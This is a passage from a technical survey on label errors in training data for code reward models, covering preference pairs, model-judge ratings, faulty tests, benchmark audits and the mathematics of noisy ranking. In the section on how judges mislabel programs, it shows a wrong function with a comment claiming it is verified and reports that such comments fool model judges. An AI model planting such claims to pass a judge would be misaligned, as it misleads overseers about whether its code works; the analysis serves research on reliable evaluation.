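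The target tasks were mainly mathematics and logic, so the main results are only indirect evidence about judging code. The 7-billion-parameter model distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical answers with 92.7 per cent accuracy after the code stage and 87.8 per cent without it. On two sets of logic questions, the code stage raised accuracy from 86.2 to 87.4 per cent and from 82.6 to 84.4 per cent. In best-of-N sampling, a model fine-tuned on 500 examples after the code stage did as well as one fine-tuned on 40,000 without it. The advantage of the code stage shrank as the fine-tuning set grew.

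It isn't clear how much of this comes from the preference labels. With a smaller model and 256 candidate answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy was 36.2 per cent with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, 37.2 per cent with the language modelling loss alone, and 41.0 per cent with both. Learning to imitate the larger model's programs, without any comparison, therefore helped about as much as learning to rank them above the smaller model's, though the two losses seem to work better together.

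In a small experiment on code, Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned two reward models on 8,500 pairs from CodeUltraFeedback, one with the earlier code stage and one without. They then used each to choose among programs for the HumanEval problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Programs per problem | Without the code stage | With the code stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
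| 2 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 68.9 | 76.8 |
| 32 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| 256 | 67.1 | 72.0 |

Without the code stage, choosing among eight or more programs was worse than taking a single sample. With it, the gain from selection was largest at eight programs and shrank to one problem at 256. AceCoder's reward model also gained little from having more programs to choose from.

When the larger model's program is always labelled as better, a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote each program instead of judging quality. If it gives every program by the larger model a score of 5 and every program by the smaller one a score of 0, its loss on each pair is −log σ(5), or about 0.007, whether or not the programs work. Suppose the larger model's program is actually better in 75 per cent of pairs. A reward model that always identified the better program, but not which model wrote it, would have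 an average loss of at least 0.56. Training would therefore favour recognising the author over recognising quality.

The figure of 75 per cent is close to what Yu and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4o to compare the programs. GPT-4o agreed with 75.12 per cent of their labels and 71.56 per cent of the labels in CodeUltraFeedback. Agreement with another model doesn't make a label correct, but these rates suggest that a substantial minority of the pairs are reversed or have no clear winner.

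Yu and colleagues also found that the preferred programs average 194.5 tokens and the rejected ones 189.9, so length alone is a poor indicator of which program is preferred. They took both models from one family because the larger DeepSeek model did better than the smaller one on every ability they measured, while models from different families had mixed strengths. This choice may also have made the two models' styles harder to tell apart.

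None of these checks measures how easily a network could identify the author. The HumanEval results are somewhat reassuring because a single model wrote all the candidates, so the reward model must have used something other than authorship to distinguish them. However, it could have learned to do this from the fine-tuning pairs.

Later work has developed the idea mainly outside code, and mostly by training the policy directly on the pairs. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), two weak answers can improve a model stronger than the ones that wrote them, provided one answer is better than the other in some informative way. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that, on reasoning problems, training on pairs that ranked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers above a 3-billion-parameter model's led to about the same performance as training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers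 from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

What a model learns from such pairs depends on how the two answers differ, and the difference can be superficial. One controlled experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used pairs that differed in their number of bold sections. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, describe model size as a noisy proxy for the quality of an individual answer. For their search tasks, they removed badly formatted answers from the preferred side but kept them on the rejected side. This teaches the required format, but it also makes correct formatting predict the label in many pairs, whatever the quality of the search. They trained several small add-ons to one model, each on pairs from a different model family, and merged them. This improved Qwen3-8B by 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search, compared with about 4.7 and 3.0 for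 the best single family.

### Ratings from a model judge

A model judge can label answers from many different models, so the label no longer depends on which model wrote the answer. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) assigned each of 10,000 programming instructions one of five criteria: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability or coding style. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each instruction. Every prompt included a randomly chosen principle related to the criterion, to make the answers more varied. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then read the four answers together and, without using execution results, gave each a rating from 1 to 5 with a written reason. The highest- and lowest-rated answers formed the preference pair, with ties broken at random.

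The rating instructions can create a shortcut. For readability, the lowest grade describes code with "little to no helpful comments/documentation", and the highest requires comprehensive comments. In one example, the judge called a program clear but gave it a 2 because its comments were minimal. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to count comments, which Liu and colleagues removed from their revision pairs to protect judgments of correctness.

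The judge may also favour a particular style. It gave the highest average ratings to GPT-4-Turbo (3.98) and itself (3.69), while the best of the other twelve models averaged 3.39. Weyssow and colleagues point out that those twelve produced the top-rated answer for 73 per cent of the instructions, which should keep a trained model from imitating a single source. But each instruction was answered by four models drawn at random from 14, so about half of the instructions would have had no answer from either GPT model. Where at least one of them took part, a GPT answer came first roughly half the time. Both models may have written better answers, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether they did or the judge favoured them.

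To check whether the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred long answers, the team compared the lengths of the best- and worst-rated ones. The distributions were similar, with the best answers slightly longer. Two of the researchers also rated 100 answers from 1 to 10 for comparison with the judge. The team counted ratings up to two points apart as agreement and used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. GPT-3.5's kappa with the two researchers was 0.83 and 0.91 on readability, but only 0.29 and 0.32 on instruction following, where the researchers' kappa with each other was 0.57.

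This check is limited because its setup differed from the original labeling. All 100 answers came from one model that the team had already trained on the GPT-3.5 ratings, and the judge rated them one at a time against a reference answer. The original labels came from comparing four answers by different models, with no reference.

Much of the gain from training on the preference pairs seems specific to the way GPT-3.5, which labeled them, rates answers. The team first fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on answers written by GPT-4, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimization. The second step raised the average rating from 5.83 to 7.08 out of 10 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 5.84 to 5.85 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and the same reference answers. When the team skipped the first step, training on the pairs raised the rating by 1.33 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge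 and by 0.36 with GPT-4-Turbo.

Training on the pairs also reduced correctness. CodeLlama solved 51.2 per cent of HumanEval problems on a single attempt after the first step and 43.1 per cent after training on the pairs, though this was still above its original 37.9 per cent. Some loss is unsurprising, since the criteria don't include whether the code works. But GPT-3.5 would have judged correctness poorly even if they had included it. When the team asked it to rate HumanEval solutions for correctness and usefulness, it gave similar ratings to programs that passed the tests and programs that failed, whereas GPT-4 gave clearly higher ratings to those that passed.

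*BigCodeArena* (2025) tests model judges, with and without the running program's output, against about 4,700 human votes on code. This is a larger set of human judgments than two researchers' ratings of 100 answers.

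## How tests and judges mislabel programs

Deciding whether a year is a leap year is a small problem, but it can illustrate most of the ways a label can go wrong. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400.

```python
def correct(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def wrong(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
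```

The two functions return different results for 1900, which was not a leap year. If the tests use only 2023 and 2024, the second function gets a false pass.

Suppose a language model adds a test for 1900 that wrongly expects True. The correct function fails this test, making it a *false fail*, a correct program that the tests label wrong. The other function passes, so a strict pairing rule would produce a reversed pair.

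False fails also happen when every expected output is right. A correct program that imports numpy fails every test on a machine without numpy, and a slow one can run out of time. Some problems have several valid outputs, but the test accepts only one. He et al. describe a real case in which the task was to divide two integers with an allowed error of 0.001. A correct program printed the quotient to ten decimal places and passed the official tests, but failed the tests in TACO, a collection of programming problems, because they compare the output with the reference as plain text.

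A *shared error* affects all programs for one problem alike. If the test for 2024 expects "yes" where the problem asks for True or False, both functions fail it and their pass rates fall by the same amount. A wrong expected output is a shared error only if no program returns it. The wrong test for 1900 is not a shared error, because one function passes it and the other fails.

Model judges make errors of another kind, because they read the program instead of running it. A judge might accept this version of the wrong function:

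```python
def is_leap_year(calendar_year):
    # Verified: handles every case correctly
    return calendar_year % 4 == 0
```

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that longer variable names, claims of authority and comments declaring the code correct make judges more likely to accept a program, whether or not it works. The effect of variable names began at two characters and grew with length. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists other biases from earlier work, including favouring answers for their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Judges also miss bugs, which was the most common reason they wrongly accepted programs in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), accounting for 37 per cent of such cases across eight models. Judges wrongly rejected some other programs over parts of Java's standard library that weren't shown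 in the code.

### Which errors are random

For training purposes, label errors are random if all correct programs for a problem are equally likely to be marked as failing, and all wrong programs are equally likely to be marked as passing. If the error depends on something visible in the program, a reward model can learn to reproduce it. With enough labels like TACO's for the division problem, the model would learn to give lower scores to programs that print ten decimal places.

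| Cause | Error | Which programs it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss a corner case | False pass | Those with that bug |
| Wrong expected output that no program returns | Shared error | All |
| Wrong expected output that matches a common mistake | False fail and false pass | Correct programs fail, those with the mistake pass |
| Test accepts only one of several valid outputs | False fail | Those that choose or format the output differently |
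| Missing package | False fail | Those that import it |
| Time limit on a busy machine | False fail | Slower ones, partly by chance |
| Judge responds to names or comments | Either | Those with that style |

Only the time limit mislabels programs in a way that is close to random within a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs on machines that were also busy with training, and the programs' speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average. A program close to its time limit would pass on some of those runs and fail on others. When the researchers built their own dataset, they dropped tests with too many timeouts or crashes.

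Test writers make mistakes on some problems more or less by chance, but a wrong test affects every correct program for that problem in the same way.

Errors in tests are less random when the model writing them has first read a faulty program. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) examines "misguided" tests, which pass on a buggy program and fail on the repaired one. For example, a model that has just read a leap-year function that wrongly returns True for 1900 may well write True as the expected output in its test. AceCoder's test writer also read a reference program, so a bug in that program could have influenced its tests in the same way.

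An error rate alone is a weak guide to how much the errors harm training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which a language model predicts the result of each test instead of running it. Replacing one such model with another changes both the number of errors and which programs they affect, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of the error rate.

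### How often model-written tests are wrong

Small models are poor at predicting expected outputs. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two models write tests for 114 contest problems. They compared each expected output with the answer from three accepted programs, using only inputs on which all three agreed. The expected output matched for 27.8 per cent of these inputs with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50.1 per cent with a 9-billion-parameter one. Each call could return up to three tests, and all the tests in a call passed this check in only 2.5 per cent of calls with the smaller model and 5.1 per cent with the larger.

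Other systems do much better. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), 75.6 per cent of the tests that could be checked on APPS had the right output. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), frontier models gave the right output for about 90 per cent of the valid inputs they wrote. Voting also helps. *X-Coder* (2026) ran eight solutions from a DeepSeek-R1 model on each test input and took the most common output as the expected one. That output was wrong 5.27 per cent of the time on 500 problems with known answers. These errors will tend to favour common mistakes, because a vote goes wrong when many solutions make the same mistake.

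Developers who have an accepted program can run it to get a test's expected output instead of having a model predict it. This avoids the model's wrong predictions, but the input may still be invalid. If a problem allows only positive years, for example, accepted programs may return anything for −4. Liang and colleagues had two doctoral students examine 300 inputs on which accepted programs disagreed or failed. Both students judged an estimated 94.4 per cent of such inputs to be invalid and 3.6 per cent to be valid.

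Tests with invalid inputs can make a test set look better than it is because they reject many wrong programs for the wrong reason. When the team altered the models' inputs to produce extra tests, the share of faulty submissions caught appeared to rise by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. After the team removed every test on which the accepted programs disagreed, the change was between −1.5 and 2.2 points.

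Many faulty tests do no damage to labels because they don't run. Of 14,320 unit tests in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), about 28 per cent were unusable, mostly because they failed to compile, failed when run or contained only a placeholder. A wrong expected output accounted for 623, or 4.4 per cent of the total. These tests are the ones likely to mislabel programs, because a pipeline can discard a test that won't compile but needs a correct program to detect a wrong expected output.

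On longer tasks, false fails can outnumber false passes. In *Veritas* (2026), coding agents wrote checks for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. Depending on the agent, the checks accepted the reference solution in only 30 to 52 per cent of tasks, although they usually rejected an attempt that did nothing. A missing verdict counted as an error, which lowers these figures somewhat. The benchmark's official tests had the opposite weakness and more often accepted wrong work.

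False passes are hard to count because the stricter tests that reveal them may also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs that passed one set of tests and failed a stricter one. The audit initially confirmed 68.8 per cent of them as wrong, but this fell to 47.6 per cent as the criteria became more precise. The other programs failed for reasons that included invalid inputs, unstated conventions, resource limits and stricter tests that rejected correct code.

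### Code and tests from the same model

*DSTC* describes a training set of about 50,000 answers that a model labelled for itself. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, which has 15 billion parameters, wrote both the programs and the tests, and execution results served as the quality check. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has 236 billion parameters, judged only 48 per cent of the answers correct.

This is a disagreement between two models, and the larger one can be wrong too. DeepSeek writes tests elsewhere in the paper and probably did here too. If its tests rejected 30 per cent of correct programs and passed 10 per cent of wrong ones, the true share of correct answers would be about 63 per cent. If they rejected only 5 per cent of correct programs but passed 20 per cent of wrong ones, it would be about 37 per cent. The figure doesn't show how many answers were right, but it suggests that passing a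 test written by the same model is weak evidence of correctness.

To get more reliable pairs from such material, *DSTC* runs every program the model writes for an instruction on every test the model writes. The leap-year problem shows how the selection works if we add a third function that always returns True.

| Program | 2024 → True | 2023 → False | 1900 → False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |
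| Divisible by 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always True | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The preferred program is the one that passes the most tests, here the correct rule. The method attaches the hardest test that this program passes (the one the fewest programs pass), which is 1900. For the rejected side, it takes the easiest test that at least one program fails, 2023, and selects the program that fails it and has the fewest passes overall. This is the function that always returns True. Each side of the pair consists of a program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and the test.

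Attaching the tests makes the order of the pair certain only in the sense that the preferred program passes its test and the rejected program fails its own, even if both tests are wrong. The policy then learns that code and test should agree, but not necessarily what the instruction asked for. If the model had generated True as the expected output for 1900, the function that only checks divisibility by 4 would have passed all three tests and become the preferred program.

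Measured with DeepSeek's tests, 51.9 per cent of preferred programs were correct, up from 45.1 per cent with the baseline pairs, and 16.7 per cent of rejected programs, down from 23.1. The pairs in the right order, with a correct program preferred to a wrong one, rose from 26.2 to 36.9 per cent. These numbers imply that reversed pairs fell from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent, and that both programs passed or both failed in 61.4 per cent of the new pairs. (The paper's text gives 36.9 per cent for such ties, the figure quoted earlier, but its table defines that number as the share in the right order.)

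Training StarCoder2 on the new pairs with direct preference optimization raised its HumanEval score from 72.0 to 74.4, while the baseline pairs lowered it to 70.1. The gap was larger with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which uses a separate good or bad label for each answer. The new data raised the score to 73.8, and the baseline data lowered it to 62.8. On MBPP the two datasets gave similar results, with the baseline pairs half a point ahead under direct preference optimization. Careful selection seems to matter more than attaching the tests, since leaving out the selection lowered the HumanEval Plus score by 4.3 points and leaving out the attached tests lowered it by 1.3.

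### Errors in human-written tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model's change to a project's code counts as correct if it passes tests from the project's own history. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, but the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined.

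The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, so one would expect a high share of unfair tests. About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each case.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description left out. For a task from the sympy project, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

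These false fails depend heavily on the program, since a solution passes if it happens to use the expected name. They can also favour models that remember details of the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them, a Django task, its reasoning recalled a parameter from Django's release notes. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to prefer the official fix over equally good solutions.

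OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers working in groups of five per task put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30 per cent. Some of the broken tasks let incorrect programs pass because their tests check too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 per cent.

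### The effect of the number of tests

When a program must pass every test, adding tests raises both the chance of catching a bug and the chance of rejecting a correct program because a test is wrong. Suppose each test has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong test fails every correct program. With n tests, a correct program fails at least one with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. If each test also has an independent 15 per cent chance of exposing a certain bug, a program with that bug passes them all with probability 0.85ⁿ.

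| Tests | Correct program fails at least one | Buggy program passes all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.03% |

With 20 tests, a third of correct programs would get the wrong label, although 98 per cent of the tests are right.

Real test sets show the same trade-off in a much weaker form. *CodeContests+* (2025) provides model-built tests for contest problems in three sizes, with about 25, 62 and 97 tests per problem. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran these on about 11 million submissions. As the number of tests grew, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 14.0 to 11.2 and then 10.7 per cent, while the share of correct programs that failed rose from 14.3 to 15.0 and then 16.2 per cent. Some of those "correct" programs may be wrong, since new tests can expose wrong programs that earlier tests had passed, as *CodeHacker*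 (2026) points out.

If the errors were independent across tests, a false-fail rate of 14.3 per cent with 25 tests would rise to about 45 per cent with 97. It rose only to 16.2 per cent, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain problems or programs, which fail with few tests and with many. Problems with several valid outputs are a likely source. Cai and colleagues found that a *checker*, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable, let more correct programs pass in every dataset they tried, and slightly more wrong ones. Bugs seem to cluster too, because most wrong programs that pass 25 tests also pass 97.

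Better tests can reduce both kinds of error at once. Cai and colleagues told GPT-5 which known programs its tests had misclassified and had it revise the tests up to three times. With about 40 tests per problem, 10.6 per cent of correct programs failed and 9.1 per cent of wrong ones passed, both lower than with the set of 97. The method needs programs already known to be right or wrong, which synthetic questions like AceCoder's lack. Aiming only at hard cases risks rejecting more correct programs. The tests that He and colleagues designed to catch slow and subtly wrong programs rejected 89.2 per cent of wrong programs in this comparison, but also 31.9 per cent of correct ones.

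The trade-off also depends on how test results are combined into a label. One wrong test is enough to fail a correct program if the program must pass every test, but it is not enough to reverse one of AceCoder's preference pairs. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 100 model-written tests by vote instead of requiring a program to pass them all. When their own 8-billion-parameter model wrote the tests, a single test rejected 38.6 per cent of correct programs and accepted 11.2 per cent of wrong ones. Voting over 100 tests reduced false rejections to 22.7 per cent but increased false acceptances to 16.5 per cent.

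## The effect of random label errors on pairwise and pointwise training

Suppose a policy writes 200 programs for one problem, and half of them are correct. The tests fail 20 of the 100 correct programs and pass 10 of the 100 wrong ones, so 30 of the 200 labels (15 per cent) are wrong. Of the 90 programs that pass, 80 are correct, and of the 110 that fail, 90 are wrong.

A developer makes a preference pair by drawing one passing and one failing program at random and labeling the passing one as preferred. There are four possible outcomes.

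| Passing program | Failing program | Probability | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 80/90 × 90/110 = 0.727 | Right order |
| Wrong | Correct | 10/90 × 20/110 = 0.020 | Reversed |
| Correct | Correct | 80/90 × 20/110 = 0.162 | No real difference |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10/90 × 90/110 = 0.091 | No real difference |

In 25.3 per cent of the pairs, the two programs are equally good or equally bad. Only 2.7 per cent of the remaining pairs have the worse program marked as better, whereas 15 per cent of single programs have wrong labels.

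The rate is low because a pair is reversed only when two errors coincide, with the correct program failing and the wrong one passing. The odds of a reversed pair against a correctly ordered one are (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.9), or 1 to 36. The share of correct programs cancels out, so the 2.7 per cent applies to easy and hard problems alike. With the error rates that He and colleagues measured for tests made by AceCoder's recipe, the same calculation gives 1.3 per cent.

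Comparing 2.7 with 15 per cent makes pairs look more reliable than they are, because the 2.7 per cent figure leaves out pairs in which both programs are correct or both are wrong. If only one program in ten is correct, the share of wrong labels on single programs falls to 11 per cent, but 53 per cent of the pairs are of this kind. Each label is also used in several pairs, so one error can affect many of them. When three of eight programs pass, the eight labels produce fifteen possible pairs, and a single false pass puts a wrong program on the preferred side of five pairs.

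### The independence assumption

The calculation assumes that label errors are random among correct programs and among wrong ones (*class-conditional noise*), and that an error on one program doesn't change the chance of an error on another.

The second assumption often fails for programs that share a test suite. The wrong leap-year test for 1900, for example, causes both a false fail and a false pass. Suppose the overall rates stay at 20 per cent for false fails and 10 per cent for false passes, but the wrong program passes only when the correct one fails. When a correct program is compared with a wrong one, the preference label is then right in 80 per cent of cases, reversed in 10 per cent, and missing in the other 10 per cent because both programs fail. Of the resulting pairs, 11 per cent are reversed, about four times the share under independence.

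### Ranking accuracy under random errors

A common measure of ranking is the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a reward model scores a random correct program above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. With noisy labels, developers can only measure how often the model scores a passing program above a failing one. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved that this measured AUC is a linear function of the true AUC.

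Write A for the true AUC, α for the share of passing programs that are wrong, and β for the share of failing programs that are correct. For a random passing program and a random failing one, the four outcomes contribute as follows:

- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β) the pair is in the right order, and the model agrees with the label with probability A.
- With probability αβ it is reversed, and the model agrees with probability 1 − A.
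- With probability α(1 − β) + β(1 − α) the two programs are equally good or bad. Because the label errors are random, the model agrees half the time.

Adding these up gives

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) · A + (α + β) / 2

In the example, α is 10/90 = 0.111 and β is 20/110 = 0.182, so the slope is 0.707. This is also the probability that a pair is ordered correctly minus the probability that it is reversed (0.727 − 0.020). A perfect ranker would have a measured AUC of 0.854, a ranker with a true AUC of 0.8 would have a measured AUC of 0.712, and random guessing would still have 0.5. The slope is positive whenever α + β is below 1, so the ranker with the highest measured AUC also has the highest true AUC.

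Label errors do shrink the measured gaps between rankers, though. A true lead of 2 points is measured as 1.4 in the example, and as 0.9 when one program in ten is correct, because the slope is then 0.446. Menon and colleagues also bound how far a scorer trained on noisy labels can fall short of the best possible AUC. Label noise increases this bound by a factor of 1/(1 − α − β), which is 1.41 in the example.

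They reached the result through *balanced error*, the average of the error rates on correct and wrong programs, which obeys the same formula. They argue that balanced error and AUC are essentially the only measures that developers can optimise on noisy labels without knowing the label error rates. Ordinary accuracy generally lacks this property.

Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, extends the analysis from measuring rankers to training them. Haddad calls a loss *order-preserving* if, for any two scorers, the one with the lower expected loss on clean labels also has the lower expected loss on noisy ones. This is useful when training stops short of the optimum, because any reduction in expected loss on noisy labels also reduces it on clean labels. Haddad also shows that training with such a loss on a finite noisy sample converges on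 the best available scorer, though more slowly as the noise increases. Some pointwise and pairwise losses are order-preserving, but ordinary logistic loss is not, and neither is RankNet loss, which has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry loss.

Haddad studies web search, where each query has its own documents, as each programming problem has its own programs. He assumes the same noise rate for every query and notes that there is no guarantee without some such assumption. Equal noise rates are not enough for pairwise measures averaged over problems, because α and β also depend on the share of a problem's programs that are correct. Haddad overlooks this in his proof for pairwise losses. With 10 per cent of labels flipped in each class, his formula always gives a slope of 0.8, but the slope for AUC is 0.8 only when half the items are relevant, and falls to 0.49 when one in ten is.

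The difference can change which reward model looks better. In the invented comparison below, the tests have the error rates from the first example. Half of the programs are correct on the easier problem and a tenth on the harder one.

| Ranker | True AUC, easier problem | True AUC, harder problem | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.686 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.677 |

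Y is better on average, but X gets a higher measured score because it does better on the problem where noise shrinks the differences between rankers less. Within a single problem, noise does not change the order of rankers.

### Pointwise training also keeps the order

None of this requires training on pairs. Take a group of programs that the model cannot tell apart, and write η for the share of them that are correct. With the error rates above, the share that passes is

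q = 0.8η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.1 + 0.7η

Cross-entropy and squared error both train the model to predict q. Since q rises with η, a flexible enough model with enough data ranks the programs in the same order as it would with clean labels. Haddad treats this as following directly from earlier work on classification.

Label errors change what the score means. Programs certain to be correct get 0.8, and those certain to be wrong get 0.1. A group of programs of which 55 per cent are correct gets 0.485, so a developer who rejects everything below 0.5 would discard it even though most of the programs are correct. The right threshold is 0.45, the score for programs that are equally likely to be correct or wrong (η = 0.5). If the false-fail and false-pass rates are equal, the threshold stays at 0.5, but the probabilities are still compressed.

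A developer who knows the error rates can recover the true probability as η = (q − 0.1) / 0.7. Menon and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the rates can be estimated from the range of the predicted probabilities. Here, predictions that run from 0.1 to 0.8 would imply error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. This correction doesn't work for a Bradley-Terry model, because its scores contain an unknown constant for each problem.

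With independent errors, the two kinds of training even learn the same gaps between programs. If programs A and B pass with probabilities q_A and q_B, and exactly one of them passes, the probability that it is A is

q_A(1 − q_B) / [q_A(1 − q_B) + q_B(1 − q_A)] = σ(log(q_A / (1 − q_A)) − log(q_B / (1 − q_B)))

This has the Bradley-Terry form, with each program's score equal to the log-odds that it passes. Pointwise cross-entropy learns the same log-odds. The odds of passing are 4 for a certainly correct program and 1/9 for a certainly wrong one, so both methods learn a gap of log 36, or 3.58. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives a 97.3 per cent preference for the correct program, which matches the 2.7 per cent reversal rate. The 15 and 2.7 per cent figures are therefore two measures of the same noise.

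Random label errors alone do not make pairwise training better than pointwise training at ranking, at least for a flexible model with plenty of data. With less data, either method may do better. Lee and colleagues find that neither is better in general, because taking differences removes errors shared by solutions to the same problem but can increase variance.

### What reversed pairs do to the Bradley-Terry loss

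Pair labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the labels of single programs, as when a model judge compares two programs and picks the worse one. Suppose this reverses a share e of the pairs at random. If the first program would be preferred with probability p without errors, the label now prefers it with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With e = 0.1, a preference p of 0.9 becomes 0.82. As long as e is below 0.5, the result stays on the same side of 0.5 as p, and a larger p still gives a larger result. When e is 0.5, every preference becomes 0.5, so the labels contain no information about p.

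Fitting these weaker preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss gives smaller score gaps. The table shows the best-fitting gap for a single pair of programs after label reversals.

| True gap | 2.7% reversed | 10% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 3.58 | 2.20 | 0.41 |

In pairwise training, random label errors shrink wide score gaps the most. With 10 per cent of pairs reversed, no gap can exceed 2.20, so a slightly flawed program and a useless one may score about the same distance below a correct one.

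The shrunken gaps are also no longer additive. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, then A leads C by 3. After 10 per cent of labels are randomly reversed, the best gaps for the three pairs are 1.12, 1.12 and 1.83, and no set of three scores can produce all of them. The fitted scores can only approximate these gaps. If every pair of programs appears equally often, the fitted scores keep the true order, because Bradley-Terry scores then rank programs by their share of wins, and random reversals move every share towards one half in the same proportion. This argument does not apply if some pairs are much more common than others.

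### Why a limited model can still be misled

AUC depends only on which program in each pair scores higher. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that Menon and colleagues' guarantee holds for measures that count correctly ordered pairs, but does not automatically hold for the smooth loss used in their place during training. The Bradley-Terry loss also depends on the size of the score gap in each pair, so a few reversed pairs with wide gaps can outweigh many correctly ordered ones.

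If a reward model orders every pair correctly with a score gap of 20, and 10 per cent of the labels are reversed, its average loss is about 0.1 × 20 = 2.0. A model that gives every program the same score has a loss of only 0.69. Haddad uses this kind of case to prove that the loss isn't order-preserving. Shrinking the gaps to 2.2 would lower the first model's loss to 0.33, but a limited model can't always shrink one gap without affecting others.

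*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) states a result that Long and Servedio proved in 2010 about convex potentials, a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. There are data that a model could separate perfectly, but on which any amount of random label flipping reduces the model to guessing if it is trained with a convex potential. The result applies to particular constructed data and to models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

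An invented code example, modelled on their construction, shows the mechanism. A reward model scores each program by a weighted sum of two numbers, the edge cases the program handles and the comments it contains. The preferred program always handles more edge cases, so counting edge cases would order every pair correctly. With clean labels, training with the Bradley-Terry loss produces weights that also order every pair correctly. Reversing the labels on 10 per cent of the pairs in each group produces the gaps in the last column, even with unlimited data.

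| Share of pairs | Preferred program compared with the other | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20 more edge cases | 2.92 |
| One quarter | 1 more edge case, 5 more comments | 1.03 |
| One half | 1 more edge case, 1 fewer comment | −0.03 |

The model puts half of the pairs in the wrong order. A large weight on edge cases would cause a high loss on the reversed pairs in the first group, because each unit of weight widens the score gap by 20, so the weight settles at 0.146. This is too small to fit the second group, so the weight on comments rises to 0.177, and one comment now adds more to the score than one edge case.

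A more flexible model would avoid the problem by giving less credit to the twentieth edge case than to the first, and a strong penalty on large weights would also avoid it. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that such a penalty makes most standard learners robust to random flips. In this example, the penalty would push the weights towards the average difference between preferred and rejected programs. That difference has a ratio of 23 to 3 in favour of edge cases, and weights in this ratio order every pair correctly.

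Modern reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two counts, so they are more likely to overfit to the label errors. A large network that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise those with reversed labels, which lowers the training loss but worsens the ranking of new programs.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses avoid the effect of random reversals altogether. Write z for the score of the preferred program minus that of the other, and ℓ(z) for the loss. A loss is *symmetric* if

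ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

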